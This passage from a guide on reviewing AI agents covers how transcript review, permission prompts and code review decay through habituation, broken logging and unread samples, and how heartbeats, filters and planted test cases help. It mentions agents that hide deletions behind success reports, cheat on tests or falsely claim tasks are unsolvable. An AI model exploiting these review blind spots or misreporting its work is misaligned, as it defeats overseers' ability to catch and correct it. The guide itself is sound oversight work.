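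The software was right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. People were less likely to notice its errors when it was very accurate. At 95% accuracy, it was wrong on only six of the 120 images, so the low-prevalence effect and trust in the software would both have increased misses. The experiment does not separate the two effects, but they also occur together when someone reviews a real system, since a reliable agent makes few mistakes.

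People also did much worse when the software overlooked a T than when it boxed the wrong letter. They could check a box just by looking inside it, but when there was no box they had to search the whole image. Similarly, someone reading an agent's transcript can quickly check a permission change that the agent mentions in its final report, but has to go through the whole run to find one that it leaves out.

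Instructions helped in one respect. Participants found more of the overlooked Ts when the researchers told them that it was most important to classify images without a T correctly. A reader who knows that omissions are the weak point may therefore check differently from one who knows only that the agent can make mistakes.

Long reliance on a machine may also reduce the ability to check it. Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose their skills and their understanding of what is happening, and the less prepared they are to step in. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They wrote a position paper, and much of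 its evidence comes from other kinds of work. If they are right, a reviewer who has skimmed for a year cannot review well again just by deciding to concentrate.

### Eleven thousand reviews of AI-written code

The most direct field evidence on reviewers of AI work comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). It covers pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that AI coding agents submitted to public GitHub projects during about seven months of 2025. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or only comment. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests, 11,429 reviews in total, and ordered each person's reviews from first to last.

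| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews shows a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages the most extreme reviews with those in between. By that measure, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The shift is real but modest, and even in the last tenth of reviews, most did not end in approval.

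The rise in approvals was specific to code written by AI. To test whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues gathered 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human requests and 30.7% of the agents'. By June, they approved 29.1% of the human requests, about 10 points less than the agents'. In July, approval of the agents' requests reached 41.7% and the human figure dropped to 22.2%, though the latter is based on only 207 reviews.

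Habituation would explain that result, but improvement in the agents would explain it equally well. All four main agents received updates during 2025. If their code got better while human code did not, careful reviewers would have approved more of the agents' code and no more of the human code.

Yu and colleagues give several reasons to favour habituation as the explanation. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers weren't approving more because later requests were shorter. When they modelled each reviewer's approvals using both experience and calendar date, experience predicted approval and the date added little. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before.

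These arguments are weaker than they appear. Comments reflect both the faults reviewers find and the effort they make. Better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and a request for changes usually needs more explanation than an approval, so approvals and comments would move in opposite directions even if everyone read just as carefully. Experience and calendar date are also hard to separate, because each person's fiftieth review comes after their first. Some reviewers may have learned to give the agents clearer tasks, in which case the code would have improved with the reviewer's experience rather than with the date.

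The timing data are also inconclusive. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that delay was probably waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. The study did not measure code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many faults reviewers let through early and late, based on defects found afterwards or faults planted deliberately.

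### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents also ask users for permission while they work. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates suggest that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show that. If 999 commands in 1,000 are safe, someone who reads every prompt carefully should approve even more than 97%. The comparison with plans is more telling. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons, including taste, while a routine command is rarely worth refusing, and this difference also contributes to the gap in approval rates.

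An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for part of the decline. Anthropic used the results to justify making its automated check the default, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers missed about 83% of these commands near the start of a session, so repetition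 seems to have made an already poor check worse. Preventing habituation would have left most of the problem in place.

Uninformative approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails, but they suggest that some users stop reading prompts because they learn so little from them.

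Experienced users may still supervise an agent after they stop approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

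The interruptions show that these users are paying some attention, but they are weak evidence that a user would catch a dangerous action. Part of the rise in interruptions is expected, because someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who has switched approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users may notice when a task is going badly but still overlook a harmful command in one that seems to be going well.

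### When reading less is a sensible use of time

Habituation helps people cope with limited attention. Brock Kirwan, one of the researchers behind the security-warning studies, said in a talk that habituation isn't necessarily bad, since the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything (Temple University, 2017). If a team kept reading just as much no matter how good its agents became, it would waste time it could use on other risks.

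The value of a careful reading depends on how many extra problems it finds. In the running example, reading carefully instead of skimming raises the hit rate by 60 percentage points, so it finds 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006 extra problems per transcript, or one in about 1,670. If careful reading takes ten minutes longer per transcript, each extra find takes about 280 hours. That could be well worth it if the problem is an agent destroying customers' data, but not if it is a badly formatted report. If the agent became ten times more reliable, each extra find would take about 2,800 hours, and the team might reasonably cut back.

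The difficulty is that the team doesn't know the prevalence. What it sees is the number of finds, which on average equals

transcripts read × prevalence × hit rate

If the finds drop from two a year to one every two years, the agent may have become four times more reliable, or the reviewer may have started skimming. The review's results don't show which happened. The pull-request study is open to rival explanations for the same reason. A reviewer who takes the drop as proof that the agent has improved, and so reads even less, may be responding to their own inattention.

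Reducing review is easier to defend when the evidence comes from outside the reviews, such as customer complaints, later audits or tests with known bad cases. Even good evidence of this kind becomes much less useful for predicting what an agent will do once a developer replaces its underlying model or gives it new permissions.

Skimming may also be in the reader's own interest, even when it is bad for the organisation. It saves the reader hours of dull work immediately, while the harm from a missed problem usually falls on someone else, perhaps months later.

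Reviewers don't always choose to read less. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said they had checked less without noticing it at the time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A tool that learned from past approvals which permissions to grant automatically could then grant permissions that a user had approved only out of habit or fatigue.

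A team can openly review fewer transcripts instead of skimming them all. If a careful reading catches 80% of bad transcripts and skimming catches 20%, reading 13 carefully catches about as many as skimming 50, since 13 × 0.8 is about equal to 50 × 0.2. The manager would then know that the week's result rests on 13 transcripts, whereas a skimmer would still log 50 as reviewed.

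## How a check can stop working without anyone noticing

Careful reading achieves nothing if the bad transcripts never arrive, or if nobody receives the reader's flags. A periodic review is a chain: records reach the reader, the reader flags the bad ones, and the flags reach someone who acts. The chance that a bad transcript in the sample leads to action is

share that arrive intact × hit rate × share of flags that reach someone who acts

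Suppose 90% of bad transcripts reach an attentive reader intact, the reader flags 80% of those, and 90% of the flags lead to action. Then about 65% of the bad transcripts lead to action (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9).

The team can't easily tell from the review's results whether the chain is intact. Even the attentive reader in the running example finds only about two problems a year, so if the chain broke in January, the team might still have little reason to suspect it by December.

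### Records that never reach the check

Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, used a device to inspect its network traffic for signs of attack. To read encrypted traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential that expires on a set date. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, nobody renewed the certificate, and the device kept letting encrypted traffic through without inspecting it. About ten months later, in May 2017, attackers broke in through a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. They sent their commands and the stolen data over encrypted connections. In 76 days they ran about 9,000 database queries and gained access to the personal information of at least 145.5 million people.

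On 29 July an administrator found the problem during a routine equipment check. After Equifax replaced the certificate and inspection restarted, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. The device could have revealed the attack sooner if it had been receiving data it could read.

The House Oversight Committee (2018), which also investigated the breach, reported that the device had been inactive for 19 months, longer than GAO's figure implies. By either account, it had stopped working long before the attackers arrived. According to the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, the company had also let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. An expired certificate on a monitor may inconvenience nobody, whereas visitors to a public website see a warning and complain when its certificate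 expires.

A device "fails open" if it lets everything through when it breaks, and "fails closed" if it blocks everything. Equifax's device failed open. If it had failed closed, the company would have lost some of its traffic, but someone would have investigated within hours. A script that draws transcripts for review can also fail either way. If it skips files it cannot read and fills the sample with others, the reader still gets 50 transcripts and suspects nothing. If it stops with an error, the team loses a morning. Delaying a weekly review does much less harm than blocking a company's traffic, so the script should normally fail closed.

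Partial failures are harder to catch. A change to the logging software might cut off long tool outputs, so that all 50 files open normally but lack the lines that would show a deletion. The script therefore needs to count the files and also check that each transcript has its expected parts.

### Warnings that never reach anyone

GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost data in January 2017 because its backups had been failing and the warnings had not arrived. An engineer repairing a standby copy of the main database mistakenly deleted about 300 gigabytes from the live database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) recounts that staff looked for the daily backup and found the storage empty. The backup tool stopped with an error whenever it ran because it was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6. The tool ran on a server that held no database, so the software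 could not detect the right version and fell back on the older one.

The system was meant to email staff whenever a scheduled job failed. But the receiving server rejected the emails because they lacked the authentication that GitLab's mail system required. Either fault alone would have done much less damage. If the emails had arrived, staff could have corrected the version long before anyone needed a backup.

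GitLab recovered most of its data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. It lost the changes made since then, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The next most recent copy was almost 24 hours old.

GitLab's staff expected an email only when something went wrong, so an empty inbox could mean either that the backups were working or that the warnings were getting lost. A transcript review has the same weakness if the reader contacts the manager only about problems. Warnings can also fail to reach people because equipment is broken. *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, a list of violations from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes a December 2025 citation against the operator of the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee for not adequately dealing with dead loudspeakers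 in its public address system. Staff could have detected an emergency and announced it to people who couldn't hear the announcement.

### Checks that people record but do not do

The middle steps of a check can fail while the paperwork stays complete. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared the records of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with video and sound from the operating room. The hospital's checklist has 28 items, which staff go through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves. A nurse ticks them off on a computer.

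On average, the records showed 89% of the items as done, but the recordings showed staff completing only 47%. The median record had 98% of its items ticked, but the observers never saw staff complete more than 72% in any operation. Staff recorded the final stage, sign-out, in 93% of operations but carried it out in 80%, so at least six recorded sign-outs never happened.

The observers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so the 47% leaves out anything that staff checked silently. Silent checks don't fully serve the checklist's purpose, though, because the whole team is meant to hear the items. On the other hand, the staff had agreed to the recording and may have been more careful than usual. The study covers one operating room, so the gap may be larger or smaller at other hospitals.

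Counting forms can mislead even when staff fill them in honestly. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, 93% of patients' charts contained the mandatory form, but only 22% of the checklists were complete. A manager who only counted forms would think compliance was nearly universal. One who read them could at least ask about the blank boxes, but would have no such prompt if staff had ticked every box automatically.

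Airline pilots have a similar problem with spoken checklists. Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights from the spare cockpit seat and noted 194 deviations from the prescribed way of doing checklists (Dismukes and Berman, 2010, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*). In 43 of them, a pilot answered without properly checking the item, and in 17, a pilot ran through the checklist from memory. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain who looked down at his flight bag and answered "Closed" to the question about doors while a cargo door was open. The first officer caught the error, but crews caught only about 14% of the checklist deviations overall.

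A pilot who answers a checklist item without looking may remember setting the switch a minute earlier, or may confuse today's flight with one of the hundreds before it. These explanations fit most such lapses better than laziness does. The switch is nearly always in the right position, so answering without looking usually has no consequence. Dismukes and Berman argue that habits of checking can slowly erode for this reason without pilots noticing. They also note that one airline's checklists contained 197 items, with several possible deviations for each, and that the rate of error per opportunity was probably well under 1%.

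Dismukes and Berman's observations also show how a person's check can come to depend on the machine it is meant to back up. The pilot who is not flying must call out about 1,000 feet before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude, at about the same moment that an automatic chime sounds. They estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time, and often made it only after hearing the chime. If someone has set the automation wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who waits for it will not call out either. Similarly, a transcript reader who opens only the files that an automated monitor has marked will not see problems in the files it failed to mark.

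Some false records are deliberate. The NRC (2018) found that at least 13 operators at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia skipped parts of their inspection rounds of equipment and plant areas between August and October 2016, but entered data in an electronic log as if they had done them. The regulator proposed a $145,000 fine, although it knew of no equipment problem that the operators had missed. The practice probably continued partly because the log looked complete and nothing broke. With 13 people involved, it is also hard to blame one bad employee.

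Supervisors do not always correct the problem when they hear of it. According to a 2016 NRC order, seven people at the Waterford plant in Louisiana skipped hourly fire patrols and falsified their logs, and a supervisor who had information about the suspected wrongdoing deliberately failed to act. In 2019 the NRC cited the plant again because staff had repeatedly failed to tour all the areas they were responsible for.

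### When the sample no longer covers what is in use

A review can also lose its value without any part of it breaking. Suppose the script in the running example draws transcripts from a list of four agents, which at first do all the work. Over the next year the company launches three more agents, which come to handle half of all runs, but nobody adds them to the list. The reader still receives 50 transcripts a week and, if the old agents behave as before, still finds about two problems a year. The weekly report looks the same, but the review can't catch problems in the new agents' runs.

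New systems may well have more faults than old ones. If old and new agents do equal numbers of runs, and one run in 1,000 is bad among the old agents and three in 1,000 among the new, then three quarters of all bad runs are outside a review that covers only the old agents.

Something similar happened at Equifax before the attack, when staff followed two security procedures and both failed. In March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team published a warning about the software flaw that the attackers later used. Equifax circulated it to its system administrators, but GAO found that the recipient list was out of date, so the people responsible for the fix never received the warning. A week after the warning, the company scanned its network for the flaw but missed it on the dispute website.

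Coverage can also shrink inside a single transcript. An agent that used to do all its own work may start handing tasks to other agents whose logs are stored elsewhere. The reader then sees the first agent delegate a clean-up and receive a message that it succeeded, but doesn't see the commands the other agent ran.

To detect drift, the team needs a count of runs that does not come from the sampling script. If the company's bill for model usage shows 200,000 runs in a month and the script's pool contains only 100,000, someone has to find out why the other 100,000 are missing. The team could make this comparison every month and require anyone who launches an agent to add it to the pool first.

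### Why organisations drop quiet checks

Even a review that works may be cut, because a manager can't easily tell it from a useless one. If each transcript takes ten minutes, the team in the running example spends about 430 hours a year to find two problems. The manager can see those hours on a timesheet, but nobody can see the harm that the two finds prevented, because it never happened. When another project needs a day a week, the manager can easily take it from the review, and nothing gets visibly worse afterward.

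Checks also lapse because their owner leaves. After losing data, the open-source project Pleroma discovered that its latest backup dated from February 2022. The backup job had either been reporting errors or had stopped running, and its emails went to an engineer who no longer worked there. The colleague who had to restore the data did not know this. A departing employee usually hands over the tasks that other people ask about, and people rarely ask about a check that hasn't reported a problem for years.

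Having several checks can make each one easier to neglect. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because staff assumed that the other backup methods were enough. But nobody was testing whether the daily backup worked. A company with an automated monitor, a weekly transcript review and a customer complaints desk could similarly neglect each one because it assumes the other two are enough.

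Stopping a review is sometimes right, for example when the agent it covers has been retired or another check has proved better at finding the same problems. But someone with authority should make that decision based on evidence and tell the people who rely on the review. If the review just lapses, they will go on treating the lack of bad news as reassurance.

### Making a broken check noticeable

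The first step is to name an owner. GitLab found that nobody had regularly tested its backups because "there was no ownership", and one of its remedies was to appoint someone responsible for keeping data safe. The owner of a transcript review need not be the reader, but they should know whether every step works and fix any that doesn't. They need a deputy to cover holidays, and flags should go to a shared address that several people monitor. If the owner or deputy leaves, they should hand over the review before they go.

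The team should expect a report every week, even when the reader finds nothing. It can be two lines long, listing the number of transcripts drawn, the number read, the agents they came from and the number flagged. If the report has not arrived by a set time, an automatic alarm should alert the owner, or the deputy if the owner is also the reader. The manager can then tell whether the reader found nothing or the review didn't happen.

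| What happened this week | If the reader reports only problems | If the reader reports every week |
|---|---|---|
| Review done, nothing found | No message | "50 read, none flagged" |
| Review done, problem found | Flag | Flag and weekly report |
| Review not done | No message | Missing report raises an alarm |

A heartbeat applies the same principle to the automated parts. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, a lesson on monitoring software, explains how to build one. An engineer creates an alert whose condition is always true, so it fires continuously. The alerting system sends it every few minutes to an outside service, along the same route as real alerts. The service raises an alarm if the alert stops arriving. The service has to be outside because a fault that disables the company's network could also disable any internal alarm.

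For a transcript review, the equivalent could be a harmless test run that each agent performs every day. The run should pass through the normal logging into the pool the script draws from, where another program checks for it. A missing run would show that the log had stopped working or that nobody had connected the agent. To check that flags still reach someone, the team could send a clearly labelled test flag each week and require the recipient to acknowledge it.

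A heartbeat can confirm only the work it depends on. Equifax's device was still passing traffic, so a signal that showed only that it was switched on would probably have continued throughout the breach. GitLab's scheduled job was also starting as planned, so a useful signal would have depended on a recent backup file of plausible size appearing in storage. After the data loss, GitLab set up a public page showing the state of its backups, and its postmortem was able to report that the latest one was already three days old.

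Finally, someone should periodically test the whole chain by using it for its real purpose. For a backup, this means restoring the data, a test GitLab planned to automate. Equifax could have sent harmless encrypted traffic that its device should flag. A review team can put a labelled bad transcript in at the start, have the reader flag it, and confirm that the person who receives the flag knows what to do and has the access to do it. Staff might discover, for example, that the only person who can shut down an agent is on leave.

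### How often to test

The right interval depends on how often the check breaks. If a monitor fails silently r times a year on average, and someone tests it every T years, it is dead for about

rT/2

of the time, as long as rT is small. The chance that it fails between one test and the next is about rT. A failure is equally likely at any point in that period, so on average it happens halfway through and leaves the monitor dead for the remaining T/2. The average dead time per period is therefore rT × T/2, and dividing this by the length of the period, T, gives rT/2.

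With r = 0.2, or one silent failure every five years, the results are as follows.

| Time between tests | Share of time dead | Days dead per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 37 |
| Three months | 2.5% | 9 |
| One month | 0.8% | 3 |
| One week | 0.2% | 0.7 |

If failures are equally likely at any time, the exact expression is 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT). It gives 9.4% for yearly testing, so the shortcut is close enough here. The shortcut becomes inaccurate when failures are frequent or tests are rare. With a test every five years, the shortcut gives 50%, while the true figure is 37%.

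A rate of 0.2 a year is not especially pessimistic. The failure rates of the parts add up, so a chain of ten parts that each fail silently once in 50 years has a rate of 0.2. Based on GAO's dates, a monthly test with encrypted traffic would have exposed Equifax's expired certificate about nine months before the attack.

The formula assumes that the team repairs a fault as soon as a test reveals it. If repairs take R years, the monitor is out of action for roughly an additional fraction rR of the time. With r = 0.2 and a month for each repair, that adds 1.7%, twice the contribution of the monthly testing interval. Even a short delay can matter. DOJ OIG's *Investigation and Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Custody, Care* (2023), an inquiry by the US Justice Department's inspector general, examined the New York jail where Jeffrey Epstein died by suicide in August 2019. The jail's video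 recorder malfunctioned on 29 July. Staff discovered the fault on 8 August but had not repaired it when Epstein died two days later.

The test must also be able to detect the failure. Suppose a monthly test catches 80% of the ways a monitor can break. The other 20% together occur at a rate of 0.04 a year, and repeating the test will never reveal them. After five years there is about an 18% chance that one of them has already disabled the monitor. In 2020 the NRC cited Vogtle for not adequately performing periodic calibrations of equipment meant to monitor the plant after an accident. The inadequate calibration dated back to the reactors' initial startup, so many years of scheduled calibrations had not corrected the problem.

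Failures also tend to cluster around changes, and the formula doesn't include this effect. A new agent or log format can break the review in the same week that it introduces new kinds of error, so the review is most likely to be not working when the team most needs it. The team should repeat the end-to-end test after every significant change as well as on a schedule.

### What a heartbeat cannot show

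None of these signals shows that the reader is reading the transcripts. A heartbeat can confirm that 50 complete transcripts reached the reader's screen and that a flag would have reached the right person, but the skimmer in the running example would pass both tests. An alarm for missing reports would also not have gone off at Vogtle, because the operators filled in their log. Such an alarm might even encourage false entries if managers press people for late reports and never check how they did the work.

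Computer records can help the owner spot some skipped reviews. If a reader reports reading 50 transcripts but opened only 12, the owner should ask why. But an open file is weak evidence of attention, and a reader who knows that the owner counts opened files can open them all in a minute. Habituation can also lead a conscientious reader to take in less of each page without noticing. To find out whether the reader would catch a bad transcript, the team has to plant an unlabeled one and see whether the reader flags it.

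## Choosing what to read, how often and how much at a sitting

A review can fail even when every transcript arrives and the reader gives each one full attention, because the sample may be too small to contain any bad ones. A team can estimate how long it will wait for its first catch:

mean wait in weeks = 1 / (transcripts read per week × prevalence × hit rate)

In the running example, the mean wait for a catch is 1 / (50 × 0.001 × 0.8), or 25 weeks. If one transcript in 100 were bad, it would be 2.5 weeks. The actual wait can be much longer than the mean. The team has a 37% chance of catching nothing in the first 25 weeks, and it would have to read for about 75 weeks to have a 95% chance of at least one catch.

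### What a random sample can and cannot find

Suppose the company's agents do 50,000 runs a week. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 50 of these are bad, so about 1,250 bad runs will have happened by the time of an average first catch. If the fault were ten times as common, the team would catch it in 2.5 weeks, but at 500 bad runs a week the total would again be about 1,250. Prevalence cancels out:

mean number of bad runs by the first catch = runs per week / (transcripts read per week × hit rate)

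A small random sample is useful for finding faults that are still worth finding after a thousand occurrences, such as an agent exaggerating its progress or skipping tests. It is unlikely to catch a single run that wipes a customer's database, because the week's sample has a one in 1,000 chance of including that run, and the reader might still miss it.

Random sampling also works well for catching common faults soon after they appear. If an update makes the agents mishandle 5% of their runs, an attentive reader has an 87% chance of catching at least one case in the next 50 transcripts.

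How often to read is a separate choice from how much. Reading 200 transcripts every four weeks catches as many problems in a year as reading 50 a week. But the transcripts in a four-week batch are two weeks old on average when the reader gets them, compared with half a week for a weekly batch. That difference hardly matters for a rare problem that takes 25 weeks to turn up. The first batch would probably reveal a common new fault, though, so most of the delay in finding it comes from the schedule. A team could read less often in quiet periods and add a batch a few days after each change to the agents.

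### Random and filtered samples

An automated filter can select transcripts that are more likely to be bad. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 transcripts are bad, and the filter selects 2,000 for people to read, including 90 of the bad ones. Then 4.5% of the transcripts they read are bad, compared with about 0.1% in a random sample.

| 50 transcripts a week, hit rate 80% | Prevalence among those read | Mean wait for a catch | Reading time per catch, at 10 minutes each |
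|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 in 10,000 bad | 0.01% | 250 weeks | 2,083 hours |
| Random, 1 in 1,000 bad | 0.1% | 25 weeks | 208 hours |
| Random, 1 in 100 bad | 1% | 2.5 weeks | 21 hours |
| Filtered, 1 in 1,000 bad before filtering | 4.5% | 4 days | 4.6 hours |

The filter lets a reader find 45 times as many problem transcripts per hour. It should also weaken the low-prevalence effect, though only about 4.5% of the transcripts the reader opens will have a problem, which is still rare by the standards of the experiments on that effect.

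CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a filter of this kind. CAISI had tested too many AI models for its staff to read every transcript, so it had three different language models check each one for cheating. Each reviewing model receives information about the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, plus an "other" category for anything else. It gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the three scores and in its published results counts cases that average at least 5. A team could lower the threshold to miss fewer problems, but it would get more false flags.

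*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from UK AISI, CAISI, the independent evaluator METR and others on building such filters, which it calls scanners. The examples use Inspect Scout, open-source software that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs, according to CAISI. In one example, the researchers wanted to find runs in which an agent had refused to do a cybersecurity task. They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed agents that refused without using any of them. A scanner based on a language model did much better, labelling 99% of 400 test samples correctly. Yet when the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, and they had to widen their definition of refusal to include this.

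The 10% of bad transcripts that a filter rejects are therefore unlikely to be a random tenth. They probably include kinds of failure that nobody thought to describe, and a team that reads only what the filter passes will never see them. The filter can also change. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) compared three language models for use in a scanner and found that the choice of model mattered. Dubois and colleagues advise retesting the whole scanner whenever its model changes.

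For these reasons, the team should keep reading a small random sample. If it reads 40 filtered transcripts and 10 random ones each week, it can expect about 1.4 catches a week from the filtered ones, compared with 1.8 if all 50 were filtered. In return, it gets some protection against faults the filter cannot recognise. If a new fault of this kind affected 2% of runs, the team would find it in the random transcripts after about six weeks on average.

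However, ten random transcripts a week are far too few to check the filter's claimed 90%. Only about one in 10,000 of the rejected transcripts is bad, so the reader would wait more than 20 years on average to catch one. To measure how often the filter misses a rare problem, the team has to test it on known bad transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend reviewing some transcripts that a scanner did not flag, and collecting more data or creating synthetic examples when a category is too rare.

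The team should record the results of the two samples separately. Over 13 weeks, the reader would flag about 19 of the 520 filtered transcripts, or 3.6%. That rate would greatly overstate the share of all runs that are bad, because the filter had already removed 98% of the runs.

### Other ways to direct the reading

A team can also choose transcripts without a language model. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that produced errors, runs that nearly reached their step limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found a shortcut. They also recommend sampling important but uncommon categories at a higher rate.

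New agents are an obvious candidate for extra review. If a new agent does 2% of the company's runs, a weekly random sample of 50 contains only one of its transcripts on average. Even if a tenth of its runs were bad, reviewers would take an average of 12.5 weeks to catch one. Reading ten of its transcripts a week would cut that to nine days.

Dubois and colleagues suggest covering more transcripts by reading only the start and end of some, or about five turns on either side of an interesting moment, though they say some transcripts should still be read in full. In the running example, reading only the start and end would be risky, because an agent that deletes files mid-run and reports success at the end would look fine. Reading the turns around each deletion or change of permissions would work better there.

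Software can also help readers navigate a long run. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that turns a transcript into an account of the agent's activities, with links to the original turns. Language models assign some of the labels in this account and can misclassify a step, so readers should also read a few stretches of the transcript that the account shows as uneventful.

### Whether to show the reader the filter's verdict

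Telling readers what the filter found saves them time but may make them rely on it too much. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested this with 152 people, recruited through a university, who looked for simulated cancers in mammograms. Each person judged 300 images, 30 of them with a cancer. The computer pointed out 20 of the cancers but gave false warnings on 90 healthy images, so it was right on about two thirds of the images.

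Participants relied too much on every version of the message. They missed fewer cancers when it was definite ("Cancer Present" rather than "Cancer Likely") and appeared only on suspicious images. In two of the four versions, every image carried a message, so any cancer the computer missed appeared with a message that cancer was absent or not likely. The participants were not radiologists, and a mammogram takes much less time to search than a transcript, so the size of the effect may be different in transcript review.

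The team should avoid labelling any transcript as clean, because a reader who receives the ten random transcripts in a folder marked "passed by the filter" has a reason to skim the only ones that could expose the filter's mistakes. The team can mix the random transcripts with the ones the filter flagged and hide the scores until the reader has reached a judgement. Radiologists often look at an image unaided before turning on a computer aid, and Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which this order produced the best cancer detection. For a transcript of several thousand lines, the team may decide that the filter's message numbers save too much time to hide. It could then hide them for a small share of transcripts and compare the results.

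### How long to read at a sitting

At ten minutes each, 50 transcripts take more than eight hours to read. Laboratory research on the vigilance decrement suggests that attention will decline well before then, and some workplaces have rules based on this idea. European airports let security staff screen X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes before a break or a change of task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) say in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that this limit probably came from vigilance research rather than studies of baggage screening.

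Studies of baggage screening have not found that 20 minutes is a critical point. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners inspect simulated baggage for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group. Breaks reduced distress but did not affect performance. The screeners became faster and raised fewer false alarms as the session went on.

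The 2023 study then tested longer sessions at a working airport for four months. 22 screeners were asked to work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20. The researchers measured hit rates using software that inserted images of fictional threats into the X-rays of real bags. Hit rates were 85.5% for the long sessions and 85.7% for the short ones. The groups also did not differ reliably in how many bags they sent for a manual search or how long they took over each image.

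An hour may still be too long for some people. Screeners in the first group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average. Their hit rate also fell over time when they had to inspect images quickly. Differences between individuals mattered much more than time on task. Most of the 15 who answered a survey afterwards found it hard to continue after 30 to 40 minutes.

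### Whether the order matters

If readers do tire, two people who read the same batch in the same order will both be tired when they reach the last cases. Reading in opposite orders would give every case at least one fresh reader. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of this idea at 46 English breast screening centres, where two people read every woman's mammograms. The trial covered about 1.19 million women and 360 readers. For each batch, typically of about 35 women, software assigned the two readers either the same order or opposite orders.

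| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women called back for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Disagreements between readers | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

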